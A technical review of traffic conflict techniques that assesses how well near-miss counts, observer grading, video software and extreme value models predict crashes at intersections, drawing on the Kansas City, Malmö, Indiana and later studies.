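Conflicts predicted a total of 10.4 left-turn crashes at locations 19 and 20, and 11 occurred. The total was accurate because the prediction was too low for location 19 and too high for location 20, and the errors cancelled out. But the predictions were higher for location 20, when location 19 had more than four times as many of these crashes, so the accurate total would not help an engineer decide which of the two to rebuild. Crash history gave the correct ranking.

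The same-direction estimate for location 19 shows how the method works and how far off it can be. Observers counted an average of 1,386 conflicts a day, and the other ten busy intersections with signals had 1.308 crashes per million conflicts. Multiplying the two gives 0.0018 crashes a day, or 0.38 a year counting only Mondays to Thursdays, with a standard deviation the team put at 0.17. Four crashes happened in 1982. Four or more crashes would be expected in about one year in 1,600 if the true rate were 0.38, and in about one year in 200 at the rate of 0.67 from crash history. The team called the result particularly unlikely. It may have been chance, or the true rate at this intersection may have been well above both estimates.

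The absolute errors of the 16 conflict-based estimates added up to 21.2 crashes, and those of the history-based estimates to 12.3. Ignoring conflicts and giving each location the average crash rate of the others in its class would have produced a total error of 19.2. That is slightly less than the error of the conflict-based estimates, although this method would have predicted only 10 crashes in all. There is therefore little sign here that counting conflicts helped to distinguish intersections in the same class.

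Crash history predicted crashes more closely in nine of the 16 cases and conflicts did in six, with one tie. Migletz and colleagues found no significant difference between the two methods and concluded that conflicts gave estimates "nearly as accurate, and just as precise" as crash history. With 16 comparisons, many of them between fractions of a crash, the test could easily have missed a real difference. At the 90 per cent confidence level, crash history was marginally better. Conflicts also had an advantage because observers counted them in 1982, the year of the crashes to be predicted, while the crash history was one to three years old.

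### Variance in place of correlation

Hauer, a consultant to the project whose working paper supplied some of its methods, made the case against correlation. In *Research into the Validity of the Traffic Conflicts Technique*, Hauer and Gårder (1986) worked out the statistics for applying their standard, which is that a technique's estimates should be right on average and have a small variance. Researchers can also use this standard to compare conflict techniques.

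For a conflict-based estimate, the Kansas City team calculated the variance like this:

Var(A) = C² × Var(R) + R² × Var(C) + Var(C) × Var(R)

Here A is the estimated crash rate, C is the conflict count at the site, and R is the crash-to-conflict ratio. The first term is the error from using a ratio that may be wrong for this site, and the second is the error from using a count that may not be typical. The third term, usually small, comes from both being wrong at once.

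This is a fairer criterion than correlation, which is lowered by noise in the crash counts. Zegeer and Deen found a correlation of 0.64 between one year's crashes at 60 Kentucky intersections and the next year's. By the reasoning in Oppe's example, even the true expected crash rates at those intersections would have a correlation of only about 0.80 with a single year's crashes. Correlation also depends on which sites a researcher chooses. The Kansas City team grouped intersections with similar traffic, which narrows the differences within each group and tends to lower the correlation.

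The variance criterion also implies that conflicts should be most useful at sites with few expected crashes. If crashes follow a Poisson distribution, a rate estimated from a record with n expected crashes has a relative error of 1/√n. If the conflict count is accurate, a conflict-based estimate has a relative error of c, the typical relative difference between a site's own ratio and the class average. Conflicts therefore give the better estimate when n is less than 1/c². That means fewer than four expected crashes if ratios typically differ from the average by 50 per cent, and fewer than one if they differ by 100 per cent.

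The Kansas City results weakly fit the pattern that conflicts are more useful where crashes are less common. At intersections with signals, where crashes were more common, crash history gave the closer prediction in six cases and conflicts in one. At intersections without signals, conflicts were closer in five cases and crash history in three. Baker had expected conflicts to be most useful at quiet junctions, and Migletz and colleagues recommended them where crash records are missing or contain too little data.

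But a surrogate that only matches crash history meets a low standard. Zegeer and Deen report that random variation in crash records had led Kentucky to wrongly identify nearly half of 209 locations as hazardous. Traffic volume is another alternative to counting conflicts, besides a short crash record at a single site. It is cheaper to measure than conflicts and correlated with crashes more often than they did in Kansas City, but the team did not try it as a predictor at the eight intersections.

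The comparison also measured precision differently for conflicts and crash history. For conflicts, the team used the uncertainty in the average ratio for a class of intersections, which is much smaller than the spread between intersections in that class. For crash history, they used the spread between single years, although the estimate was a three-year average, with a standard error about 1.7 times smaller. Both choices favoured conflicts, but the team also put conflicts at a disadvantage by treating differences in conflict counts between intersections as uncertainty about the count at one intersection. These problems make the finding of equal precision hard to interpret.

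A small variance is also of little use if the estimates are wrong on average, and the class ratios overestimated crashes by a third at the intersections used to calculate them. Hauer and Gårder asked a better question than earlier researchers had, but the Kansas City data can't answer it in favour of conflict counts, because there were too few data and the comparison was biased towards those counts.

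Johnsson, Laureshyn and D'Agostino (2021), in *A relative approach to the validation of surrogate measures of safety*, proposed testing only for relative validity, which researchers can do without crash records from the places they observe. Locations 19 and 20 are only one pair, but they are a reason not to assume that comparisons between locations will be right when the predicted crash counts are wrong.

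### Combining conflicts with crash history

An engineer who has both kinds of data need not choose between them. Migletz and colleagues give a formula that weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, so that the more precise one counts for more:

combined estimate = (A₁/V₁ + A₂/V₂) ÷ (1/V₁ + 1/V₂)

A₁ is the estimate from conflicts and V₁ is its variance. A₂ is the estimate from crash history and V₂ is its variance. The variance of the combined estimate is 1 ÷ (1/V₁ + 1/V₂), which is smaller than both V₁ and V₂.

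For left-turn crashes at location 20, the estimate from conflicts was 6.51 a year, with a variance of 20.4, and the estimate from crash history was 3.33, with a variance of 4.33. Because its variance is lower, the crash history estimate gets 82 per cent of the weight in the combined estimate, which is 3.88 with a variance of 3.57. Two such crashes occurred in 1982.

The formula assumes that both estimates are right on average, that their errors are independent and that the variances are known. Three years of crashes are too few to establish a variance. Location 12 had no same-direction crashes from 1979 to 1981, so the team's method gave its history a variance of zero, which treats such a crash as impossible. The combined estimate was therefore also zero, and the several hundred conflicts counted each day had no effect on it. For same-direction crashes at location 19, the conflict estimate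 had a variance of 0.029 and the history a variance of 1.32, so the combined figure was 0.39, almost the same as the conflict estimate, which had predicted badly.

Across all 16 cases, the combined estimates were off by a total of 13.4 crashes, compared with 12.3 for crash history alone. That difference is too small to be evidence against the formula, which is sound when its inputs are sound, but adding conflicts did not visibly improve the estimates. Migletz and colleagues attributed most of the scatter in their ratios to the crash records, since conflict counts varied only about half as much between intersections. They advised anyone repeating the work to count conflicts for only one or two days at each site and use the effort saved to study more intersections and collect more years of crash data.

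## Judging how serious a near miss is: human observers and video software

The Kansas City team counted slight conflicts along with serious ones because serious ones were too rare. Several European teams instead graded each conflict by how near it came to a crash, and gave most weight to the serious ones. A roadside observer has only a moment to grade each conflict. The count is useful only if other observers would grade the same events similarly and the grades are related to crashes.

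### The Swedish technique

Researchers at Lund University developed the Swedish technique in the 1970s. Under Laureshyn and Várhelyi's rules, an event counts as a conflict only if two road users were on a collision course. The observer notes who reacted first, then estimates that person's speed at that moment and the distance left to the collision point. Dividing the distance by the speed gives the time-to-accident, which is the TTC when the evasive action starts. A driver who brakes at 36 km/h (10 m/s), 15 metres short of the collision point, has a time-to-accident of 1.5 seconds. If both road users react at once, the observer works out the figures for both and keeps the milder result.

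An early version treated every conflict with a time-to-accident below 1.5 seconds as serious. But a fast car needs more time to stop than a slow one. A car that brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* travels *v*²/(2*a*) before it stops, so it can avoid reaching the collision point only if its time-to-accident is at least *v*/(2*a*). With hard braking of 7 m/s², the minimum is 0.6 seconds at 30 km/h and 1.2 seconds at 60 km/h. The later version therefore uses a chart of speed against time-to-accident. Curves based on a car's ability to stop on dry asphalt divide the chart into numbered severity levels, and conflicts above level 26 are serious.

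Observers train for a week with lectures, filmed conflicts and roadside practice. Working in sessions of one or two hours, one observer can cover a simple four-way intersection with up to 22,000 vehicles a day. In a before-and-after study, the same person should watch from the same spot both times.

The chart suits cars better than pedestrians or cyclists. Drivers brake in more than 90 per cent of their evasive actions, but cyclists often swerve, and pedestrians can stop almost instantly. Pedestrians and cyclists are also slow, so a conflict gets a low severity level when they are the first to react. In Laureshyn and Várhelyi's example table of 14 conflicts involving cyclists, 13 are at level 24 or 25. In one of these, the person who reacted first was travelling at 11 km/h and had 0.8 seconds left before a collision.

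Svensson suggested lowering the threshold for a serious conflict to level 25 or 24. Another proposal is to use the motor vehicle's speed regardless of who reacts first, although a conflict between a car and a pedestrian would still score the same as one between two cars. Under either change, more conflicts would count as serious, so engineers would need a new crash-to-conflict ratio.

Other researchers use different thresholds. Hayward suggested a threshold of 1.0 second for the lowest TTC. A Canadian team used a PET of 1.5 seconds, while a Dutch technique called DOCTOR treats a PET below 1 second as critical in towns. The choice of threshold does not always change the result. In Kraay's *Proceedings of the Third International Workshop on Traffic Conflicts Techniques* (1982), Richard van der Horst compared two crossings on a Dutch cycle route, one with a speed hump 5 metres before the cycle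 track and one with the hump right beside it. The second crossing had more conflicts relative to its traffic whether he set the limit at 1.0, 1.25 or 1.5 seconds. But at Johnsson's nine Scandinavian intersections, conflicts tracked crashes much less closely with a TTC limit of 1.5 seconds than with one of 2 seconds.

### Hydén's comparisons with crashes

Christer Hydén first compared serious conflicts with crashes at 50 intersections in Malmö. *Relations between serious conflicts and traffic accidents* (Hydén, 1975) found that the relation between the two depended mainly on the kind of road user involved and the average speed of traffic through the intersection. A single factor for converting conflicts to crashes would therefore not work everywhere. For example, Sweden has separate conversion factors for cars meeting at right angles and at smaller angles. One is 4.5 times the other, so an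 engineer who used the wrong one would misjudge the crash rate by that much. The 1975 analysis was preliminary and explored which variables mattered, which is a weaker test than predicting crashes at new intersections.

Hydén (1987), in *The development of a method for traffic safety evaluation*, examined whether conflicts and injury crashes develop in the same way. According to Svensson, the two overlapped considerably in speed and time-to-accident, though crashes tended towards higher speeds and shorter times, and similar proportions of road users braked or swerved in each. This is better evidence that conflicts and crashes lie on a continuum than a correlation between their counts, because it compares the events themselves.

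But it has two weaknesses. Hydén could compare events only from the moment somebody reacted, so the comparison leaves out crashes where nobody reacted. He also tried several definitions of a serious conflict, and Svensson reports that at least one gave a logical pattern, with severity rising smoothly from conflicts to crashes. The result would be stronger if he had chosen that definition before looking at the data.

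Svensson cites her 1992 validation work as showing that, where crashes are few, conflicts estimate the expected crash rate better than crash records do. This agrees with Hauer and Gårder's reasoning about variance. Laureshyn and Várhelyi cite the same work when they say that serious conflicts convert into expected crashes "with a reasonable accuracy", but on the next page they list as one of the technique's limitations that the conversion "is not very accurate". These statements could both be true if the conversion is accurate for an average over many sites but not for a single site.

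It is also unclear how far the Swedish definitions apply elsewhere. In *Methods for Assessing Traffic Safety in Developing Countries*, Almqvist and Hydén (1994) trained eight officials and police officers in Cochabamba, Bolivia, for a week and had them observe three intersections. Almqvist and Hydén concluded that the technique needed no changes, because the types of conflict and their severity were much like those in Sweden. Conflicts were more frequent than in Sweden, which they considered reasonable given the number of crashes. Cochabamba had 115 road deaths in 1992, while Gothenburg, a Swedish city of about the same size, had 15 in 1991. But a difference between whole cities is weak evidence about the crash-to-conflict ratio at a Bolivian intersection. A later comparison of Jordan and Sweden found that the best definitions for predicting crashes in one country were not always the best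 in the other, and that users would at least need local conversion factors.

### How consistent observers are

The British technique relies more on the observer's judgement than the Swedish one does. Chris Baguley of the Transport and Road Research Laboratory describes it in Kraay's proceedings. The observer rates four things: how long before the possible collision the evasive action began, how hard the driver braked or swerved, whether the driver did one or both, and how far apart the vehicles were at the end. A table converts the ratings into a grade from 1 to 5, and grades 2 to 5 are serious. If a driver with a moderate amount of time brakes moderately hard, the conflict is grade 1 when the vehicles end more than two car lengths apart and grade 3 when they end within one car length of each other. The Swedish technique would give both events the same score, because its score doesn't depend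 on what happens after the driver reacts.

For her 1984 Nottingham thesis, *The Development of the Traffic Conflicts Technique*, Angela Lightburn had observers grade filmed conflicts more than once and correlated each person's grades with their own earlier ones. The correlations ranged from 0.30, which is weak agreement, to 0.91, with an overall figure of 0.65. Keeping only the best observers raised the overall figure to as much as 0.88. These observers were just as consistent when she tested them again, which suggests that they were better at the task rather than lucky the first time.

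Lightburn then compared the four ratings with the older method, in which observers chose a grade directly. The ratings raised observers' consistency with themselves from 0.73 to 0.80 and their agreement with experts from 0.66 to 0.76. But observers reported fewer conflicts when they moved from film to the street. Grading an event on a screen is easier than noticing it in traffic, so reliability figures from film are probably too high.

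Finally, Lightburn sent the best observers to eight urban T-junctions. With rear-end conflicts left out, conflicts per vehicle had a rank correlation of 0.79 with crashes per vehicle, which explains 62 per cent of the variation. Using rates removes the simplest effect of traffic volume, although dividing both counts by the same number of vehicles can create some correlation. It did not in P. J. Cooper's Canadian data, where the correlation between the two rates was close to zero.

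With only eight junctions, the correlation of 0.79 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.96 by the usual approximation, so the true share of variation explained could be anywhere from 4 to over 90 per cent. Lightburn compared her figure of 62 per cent with a maximum of 77 per cent, which she got by squaring the observers' reliability of 0.88. By Oppe's reasoning, the maximum is the reliability itself, 88 per cent, before allowing for noise in the crash records, so her result was a little further from the maximum than she thought.

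Lightburn excluded rear-end conflicts because they were common but led to few reported injury crashes. American studies had already found the same pattern, so her reason was not an excuse for a poor result. But the exclusion limits the technique, because engineers get no warning of rear-end crashes from a count that omits rear-end conflicts.

She also looked for a cheaper substitute. Ordinary drivers, driving instructors and traffic engineers judged the danger of the junctions from maps and photographs, and some drivers and instructors judged them on site. Judgements from maps and photographs tended to correlate negatively with crashes. The instructors' on-site judgements had the highest correlation, at 0.44, and adding traffic flows never raised a correlation above 0.46. None of these correlations was statistically significant, but with only eight junctions, the gap between 0.44 and 0.79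 could also be due to chance.

The number of conflicts per injury crash varied widely even within British data. It was 125 for vehicles turning right out of the minor road, 275 for the T-junctions as a whole, and 2,000 at rural dual-carriageway intersections in an earlier study by Older and Spicer. Lightburn concluded that engineers could use the technique to evaluate small changes to an urban T-junction. If they replaced the junction with a mini-roundabout, they would need to know the ratio for roundabouts too.

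V. A. Güttinger's study of child pedestrians, also in Kraay's proceedings, is more convincing on traffic volume. He chose 25 stretches of road in four Dutch municipalities. Police had recorded between zero and five crashes involving child pedestrians on each stretch in five years. Observers watched each stretch for 34 hours and counted a conflict as serious when somebody reacted suddenly and the two parties came within about a metre of each other. Serious conflicts correlated with crashes at 0.51, compared with 0.35 for all encounters. The correlation stood out only when the measure combined suddenness and closeness.

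The correlation rose to 0.82 when Güttinger left out conflicts with cyclists. This exclusion, unlike Lightburn's, corrected a mismatch between conflicts and recorded crashes, because collisions between cyclists and pedestrians seldom caused injury and so seldom entered the crash record. The best measure of traffic had a correlation with crashes of only 0.44. With exposure held constant, the correlation between serious conflicts and crashes was still 0.77 or higher, while Cooper's had mostly disappeared. Residents' opinions of the road's safety were only weakly related to crashes.

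This is some of the best early evidence that counts of serious conflicts measure more than the amount of traffic. But Güttinger chose sites with a range of crash counts, which tends to raise a correlation, and he warned against applying the figure to roads in general. He thought the technique was suitable for comparing places but not yet for predicting crash rates.

### Eight teams at three intersections

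In the summer of 1983, teams from eight countries watched the same three intersections in Malmö at the same time for nine days. Grayson and colleagues report 973 events that at least one team recorded as a conflict, including two minor collisions. The table gives the conflicts each team recorded at each site, from the part of the data the teams used for their safety reports.

| | Intersection 1 (no signals) | Intersection 2 (no signals) | Intersection 3 (signals) |
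|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 102 | 225 | 52 |
| Canada | 76 | 142 | 81 |
| Germany | 70 | 127 | 41 |
| Finland | 88 | 107 | 31 |
| United States | 56 | 103 | 42 |
| Austria | 56 | 89 | 34 |
| France | 41 | 75 | 37 |
| Sweden | 34 | 38 | 21 |
| Hours watched | 14.5 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| Recorded crashes a year | 4.2 | 10.0 | 7.0 |

The British team recorded four times as many conflicts as the Swedish team. Part of the difference arose because some teams included minor events they would normally ignore. But the teams also noticed different events. On average, fewer than two of the eight teams recorded each conflict, and only 111 of the 973 conflicts were recorded by four or more teams.

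Grayson and colleagues then looked for a common scale behind the teams' severity scores and found one that correlated with every team's scores. They concluded that the teams disagreed mainly about which events were conflicts, and largely agreed on severity once they had noticed an event. But the agreement was moderate. The common scale accounted for 42 per cent of the variation in scores, and correlations between pairs of teams ranged from 0.11 to 0.53. Even these figures overstate the agreement, because the statistical method gave each team's grades the numerical values that made the teams agree most.

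A Dutch team used video to measure speeds and distances in the conflicts that at least four teams had recorded, and in a few others that one team considered severe. The lowest TTC was the single measure that correlated best with the common severity score, at 0.60. The correlation was 0.55 for the smallest distance between the road users and 0.41 for the kind of road users involved. All three combined had a correlation of 0.68, which leaves more than half of the variation in the score unexplained. PET had almost no relation to severity, and the team could not calculate it for 43 of the 117 conflicts, mostly because somebody had stopped.

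Observers evidently considered more than their instructions told them to. They rated conflicts with pedestrians as more severe than conflicts between cars, which makes sense if severity includes how badly someone might be hurt. The Swedish team's scores followed TTC less closely than expected, even though the Swedish technique depends on time and speed. The Canadian team's scores were only weakly related to PET, the measure the team was supposed to use.

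Agreement between the teams doesn't make the techniques valid, because all eight could agree about which events look dangerous and be wrong about which ones lead to crashes. Grayson and colleagues say they never intended the study as validation, but they were encouraged that every team ranked intersections 1 and 2 in the same order as the crash records. The teams were watching the same traffic, so this amounts to one test, which a guess would pass half the time. The result is slightly stronger than that suggests, because intersection 1 carried somewhat more motor traffic than intersection 2, and a traffic count would have given the wrong order.

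Elsewhere in the table, conflicts match crashes less well. The teams watched intersection 2 for two hours longer than intersection 1. Per hour, the Swedish team recorded about the same number of conflicts at both, 2.3, although intersection 2 had more than twice as many crashes. Intersection 3 had more crashes a year than intersection 1, but seven of the eight teams recorded fewer conflicts there. This reversal may be due to chance, because intersection 3's crash record covered only the two years or so since the city installed signals there. It is also consistent with Svensson's remark that signals reduce conflicts by more than they reduce crashes.

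The teams that wrote safety reports also agreed on what was wrong at each site, but their diagnoses did not always match the crash record. At intersections 1 and 2 they blamed right-angle conflicts, which matched the most common type of crash. At intersection 3 they blamed drivers turning left across oncoming traffic, but only 3 of the 15 crashes there were of that type, while 7 of the 11 crashes between cars were rear-end collisions. Two of the left-turn crashes injured a cyclist, so the diagnosis fit injuries better than it fit crashes overall.

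Researchers also checked the Swedish observers' estimates against the video. Svensson reports Hydén's finding that their estimates of time-to-accident were wrong by only 0.05 seconds on average, and that their speed estimates were about 3 km/h too low. The average time error was small partly because observers tended to overestimate short times and underestimate long ones, so the errors offset each other. Overestimating the short times makes the closest calls look less serious than they were.

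Observers also missed about 26 per cent of the conflicts that they should have recorded. This does little harm if the share stays constant, because the crash-to-conflict ratio accounts for it, but a change in the share is more serious. If an observer missed 26 per cent of conflicts before a repair and 10 per cent after it, the count would rise by 22 per cent even if the actual number of conflicts stayed the same.

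### From observers to video software

Exact measurement was slow in 1983. The Dutch team's operator marked points on each road user in four video stills per second of traffic, and took about 36 hours to analyse 132 events of 16 seconds each. Software can now detect and track road users in video automatically. This should reduce the number of missed conflicts, because human observers get tired and look away.

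Software makes other mistakes. In 2018, Laureshyn and Várhelyi considered it hard to keep a program's performance stable over days of changing light, weather and traffic, even if its settings worked well for a short period. Large vehicles hide pedestrians and cyclists from a low camera, so Laureshyn and Várhelyi recommend mounting it at least 7 or 8 metres up. Moving shadows cause errors in programs that analyse ordinary video. Thermal cameras avoid that problem, but they cost more, record less detail and work less well when the asphalt is hot.

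Better software can reduce these errors, but automation has also changed what researchers measure. A program can easily find the lowest TTC. Identifying when someone began to react is much harder, because a record of speeds often doesn't show clearly where ordinary slowing becomes evasive braking. Video studies have therefore almost entirely replaced time-to-accident with the lowest TTC. Hydén's comparison with crashes was based on the moment evasive action began, so it does not automatically support using the lowest TTC instead.

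Precise measurement has also raised doubts about what observers were counting. Laureshyn and Várhelyi report that in many conflicts observers had scored as serious, the road users were not strictly on a collision course and would have missed each other by a fraction of a second. A program that applied the definition exactly would discard these events. Whether it should discard them depends on whether they help to predict crashes, which more precise video cannot settle. A program also finds only what its definition covers, and software that scores the outputs of AI models has the same limit. Laureshyn and Várhelyi advise researchers to visit the site and check the events a program selects.

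Anybody who switches from observers to software also needs to compare the new counts with crashes again, because a conversion factor fitted to human counts already allows for the conflicts that people miss. If observers missed 26 per cent of conflicts and a program missed none, the program would count 35 per cent more conflicts on the same road, and the old factor would predict 35 per cent too many crashes.

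*Potential and Systematisation of Video-based Analysis of Bicycle Conflicts* (2024), a Swiss study using recordings from Zurich, argues that existing video methods underestimate how badly a cyclist could be hurt because they do not properly account for weight, speed and the angle of collision. The Swedish chart had a similar fault when people filled it in by hand, and software will repeat it if it uses the same time limit for cars and bicycles.

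## Estimating crashes from near misses alone: post-encroachment time and extreme value theory

Every conversion factor described so far came from crash records, and a factor that suits one set of roads can be badly wrong for another. In *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, a report for Indiana's transportation department, Songchitruksa and Tarko tried to estimate crashes at each intersection from its own near misses, without a conversion factor. They used extreme value theory, a branch of statistics for estimating how often events more extreme than any yet observed will occur. Engineers use the theory to estimate how high the sea will rise once in a hundred years, and some AI researchers now use it to forecast rare behaviour by AI models.

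Songchitruksa and Tarko studied right-angle collisions at intersections with traffic lights and filmed eight hours of traffic at each site. They tried two video detection systems, but neither measured PET accurately enough, so they measured it by hand, frame by frame. They recorded every PET of eight seconds or less.

### From closest calls to a crash probability

Songchitruksa and Tarko negated every PET, so 1.2 seconds became -1.2, and a crash, which is a PET of zero or less, became a value of zero or more. Closer calls then have larger values, which suits extreme value theory because its formulas describe the largest values in a set. The researchers divided the day into 15-minute blocks and took the largest negated PET, the closest call, from each. Eight hours of video give up to 32 of these values.

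Under broad conditions, the largest values from long blocks approximately follow one family of curves, the generalised extreme value distribution, whatever the distribution of the individual values. Songchitruksa and Tarko fitted a curve from this family to the closest calls and used it to calculate the probability that the largest value in a block reaches zero:

P = 1 - exp(-[1 - ξμ/σ]^(-1/ξ))

P is the probability of a crash in one block, and exp is the exponential function. The location μ, in seconds, is roughly where the closest calls are centred. The scale σ, also in seconds, measures how widely they spread. The shape ξ, which has no unit, controls how quickly the curve falls away beyond the data. If ξ is negative, the curve ends at a maximum value of μ - σ/ξ, and P is zero if that maximum is zero or below. If ξ is zero or positive, the curve has no upper limit. When ξ is exactly zero,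 the formula becomes P = 1 - exp(-exp(μ/σ)).

Multiplying P by the number of blocks in a year gives the expected number of crashes. Indiana averages 12.09 hours of daylight a day, so a year has about 17,650 daytime blocks (12.09 × 365 × 4). The calculation assumes that the eight hours on film were typical of daytime traffic all year.

### How much depends on the shape

Suppose the closest calls at an intersection are centred on a PET of about 3 seconds, so μ is -3, and suppose σ is 0.6. The table gives the results for four values of ξ.

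| Shape ξ | Largest possible negated PET (seconds) | P per block | Crashes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| -0.05 | 9 | 0.0032 | 56 |
| -0.10 | 3 | 0.00098 | 17 |
| -0.15 | 1 | 0.0001 | 1.7 |
| -0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, μ divided by σ is -5, so the term in square brackets is 1 - (-0.10 × -5), or 0.5. Raising 0.5 to the power of 10 gives 0.00098, and P is almost exactly the same.

These curves are hard to tell apart with eight hours of video. Under both the first and the last, half of the blocks have a closest call below about 2.8 seconds. The closest call of the day, which is roughly the PET that only one block in 32 falls below, is 1.1 seconds under the first curve and 1.5 seconds under the last. Yet one curve predicts 56 crashes a year and the other predicts none.

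In Songchitruksa and Tarko's fits, the standard error of ξ ranged from 0.056 to 0.225 and was mostly near 0.1. If the estimate of ξ in the example were -0.10 with a standard error of 0.1, values within one standard error would imply anywhere from no crashes to 119 a year, even if μ and σ were known exactly.

### Using every near miss beyond a threshold

Taking one value per block wastes data, because the second-closest call in a busy quarter of an hour may be closer than anything in a quiet one. Songchitruksa and Tarko reduced the waste by using the two or three largest values in each block at busier sites. The peak-over-threshold method instead uses every event beyond a chosen threshold and fits a different curve to them, the generalised Pareto distribution. The probability that one of these events is a crash is then:

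R = [1 - ξu/σ]^(-1/ξ)

Here u is the threshold, written as a negated time, and σ and ξ are the scale and shape of the new curve. If the threshold is a PET of 1.5 seconds, u is -1.5. With a scale of 0.4 and a shape of -0.2, the bracket is 1 - 0.75, or 0.25. Raising that to the power of 5 gives about one crash per thousand events, so an intersection with 2,000 such events a year should have about two crashes a year.

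The analyst has to choose the threshold. A loose threshold includes ordinary traffic, which may follow a different curve, and a strict one leaves too few events to fit. Analysts usually try many thresholds and look for a range in which the fitted parameters hardly change, which takes some judgement. *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation in peak over threshold* (2025) presents a newer method that estimates the threshold as part of the model.

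Studies differ on which of the two approaches is better. *Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches* (2014) applied both to the PETs of 4,189 lane changes, recorded for about three hours at each of 29 freeway segments. The threshold method made better use of the data and gave more accurate and reliable estimates, although the paper limits this conclusion to short observation periods.

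Farah and Azevedo (2017), in *Safety analysis of passing maneuvers using extreme value theory*, found that block maxima gave more stable results, while estimates from the threshold method responded more consistently to driving conditions. They studied the risk of a head-on collision when a driver overtakes on a two-lane road. A hundred experienced drivers completed 1,287 passes in a simulator, and Farah and Azevedo measured the TTC with the oncoming car at the end of each pass. The researchers left out the nine passes that ended in a collision when fitting the curves, and checked the fitted curves against data from a second simulator experiment.

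A simulator lets researchers observe near misses and collisions under the same conditions. But seven collisions per thousand passes is far more than any real road could have, probably in part because nobody gets hurt in a simulator. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the statistical method than about the rate of head-on crashes on highways.

### The Indiana estimates and the crash records

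Songchitruksa and Tarko first kept μ, σ and ξ constant throughout the day, but these models predicted no crashes at 12 of 16 intersections. They then let μ change from one time block to the next with the number of PETs under 4.5 seconds and, at four sites, with traffic volume as well. At the site with the most crashes, each additional short PET moved μ 0.3 seconds closer to zero. They also dropped four sites with too few short PETs to fit reliably.

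The table compares the estimates for the remaining 12 sites with four years of daytime right-angle crashes from police records.

| Site | PETs of 6 s or less in 8 hours | Recorded crashes | Estimated crashes | 95% interval for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87905 | 31 | 1 | 0.0 | 0 to 291 |
| 87906 | 98 | 6 | 6.5 | 0 to 169 |
| 87907 | 54 | 3 | 0.0 | 0 to 0 |
| 87909 | 268 | 7 | 9.6 | 0 to 657 |
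| 87915 | 116 | 3 | 1.4 | 0 to 44 |
| 87930 | 38 | 0 | 0.0 | 0 to 112 |
| 87933 | 104 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 to 100 |
| 97901 | 311 | 18 | 35.6 | 0 to 850 |
| 97903 | 327 | 7 | 387.0 | 4 to 1,981 |
| 97905 | 106 | 7 | 0.0 | 0 to 0 |
| 97911 | 69 | 4 | 0.0 | 0 to 253 |
| 97920 | 79 | 1 | 0.0 | 0 to 0.002 |

The recorded count fell inside the interval at nine of the 12 sites, but the intervals were too wide for this to mean much. The narrowest of these nine intervals ran from 0 to 44 crashes, at a site with three recorded crashes.

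At the other three sites, the model put the probability of any crashes close to zero, but all three had crashes. Site 97905 had seven, although its fitted curve implied that the shortest PET in four years would be about 1.8 seconds. Songchitruksa and Tarko found that it had rained there for part of the afternoon they filmed, and suggested that drivers had left longer gaps to compensate, which would have made a fairly dangerous intersection look safe.

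In *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006) also made the reverse comparison, checking whether each estimate fell within the range of crash rates consistent with the site's police count. They reported that the estimates did so at seven of the 12 sites. Two of the seven appear to be sites with one crash and an estimate of zero, which is just below the range. The test is lenient, since estimating 4.8 crashes at every site, the average of the 12 police counts, would have passed at ten. Calculating that average does require crash records, which the extreme value method does not need.

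Songchitruksa and Tarko were encouraged by a correlation of 0.93 between estimated and recorded crashes. That figure excludes site 97903, where the estimate was 387 and police recorded seven, and depends heavily on site 97901, which had the most crashes. The correlation is about 0.64 without either site and about 0.22 with all 12 sites. A plain count of PETs of six seconds or less has a correlation of about 0.76 with crashes across all 12. Someone who only wanted to rank these intersections could therefore have counted short PETs without fitting curves. A count alone can't estimate the number of crashes, but the estimates from the curves were rarely precise enough to use.

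Extreme value models can also give a return level, which is the closest call to expect once in a given period. Songchitruksa and Tarko's four-year return levels had a correlation of 0.63 with crashes across all 12 sites and were much less uncertain than the crash estimates. The freeway study also recommended return levels, because its crash estimates varied so much. Return levels may help engineers compare sites, but there is no direct way to convert them into crash counts.

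### How many weeks of video would be enough

Songchitruksa and Tarko attributed most of the uncertainty to having only eight hours of data per site, and used a simulation to estimate how much more they needed. They generated artificial PETs for two of the intersections and refitted their model to increasingly long samples. With 30 to 50 eight-hour days of data, the estimates became about as precise as those from four years of crash counts. Their 2006 article gives the observation period needed as three to six weeks. Songchitruksa's doctoral dissertation, *Innovative non-crash-based safety estimation*, equates a few weeks of PETs with three years of crash counts.

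Either would be a large saving if it held on real roads, but the simulation could not test whether it does. Songchitruksa and Tarko drew the artificial PETs from curves they had adjusted to produce the number of crashes in the police records. Near misses and crashes therefore followed the same curve by construction, and the simulation measured only how quickly random error shrinks with more data. If they follow different curves on real roads, filming for longer would not correct the estimate.

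The simulation also showed that block length matters. With about six PETs in each block, the model predicted too few crashes even after many days, but this bias disappeared with 12 or more per block. Half of the sites in the table had fewer than 100 PETs of six seconds or less in 32 blocks, an average of about three per block at most, which may help explain why so many of their estimates were zero.

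### Later comparisons with crashes

The best coverage comes from a much larger application on an Italian highway. Orsini, in *A Conflict-Based Approach for Road Safety Analysis*, used radar sensors to measure TTC at several points along the road and converted the results into crashes per year. The recorded average fell inside the 95% interval at about 90% of the points, which is close to the expected 95% and better than the result in Indiana. But wide intervals can also produce high coverage, so coverage alone does not show that the estimates are useful.

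*A cross-comparison of different extreme value modeling techniques* (Niu, Sayed and colleagues, 2024) compared several kinds of model at four signalised intersections in Surrey, British Columbia, using PET and a modified form of TTC, separately and together. With the threshold method, a varying threshold gave more accurate crash estimates than a fixed one. With a single measure, the better method depended on the measure, but the most accurate model overall combined both measures with a varying threshold. Four intersections are very few for choosing between so many models, and one more could easily change which comes out most accurate.

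*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) applied the threshold method to simulated traffic at five signalised intersections in Leeds. The simulated drivers were trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic in 19 countries. The researchers simulated an hour of traffic five times at each intersection. When they fitted a curve to each hour and averaged the results, the estimates for all five intersections fell inside the 95% intervals around the crash records for 2021 to 2023. When they instead fitted one curve to the pooled hours, which should be steadier, only three estimates fell inside the intervals, and the other two were almost zero.

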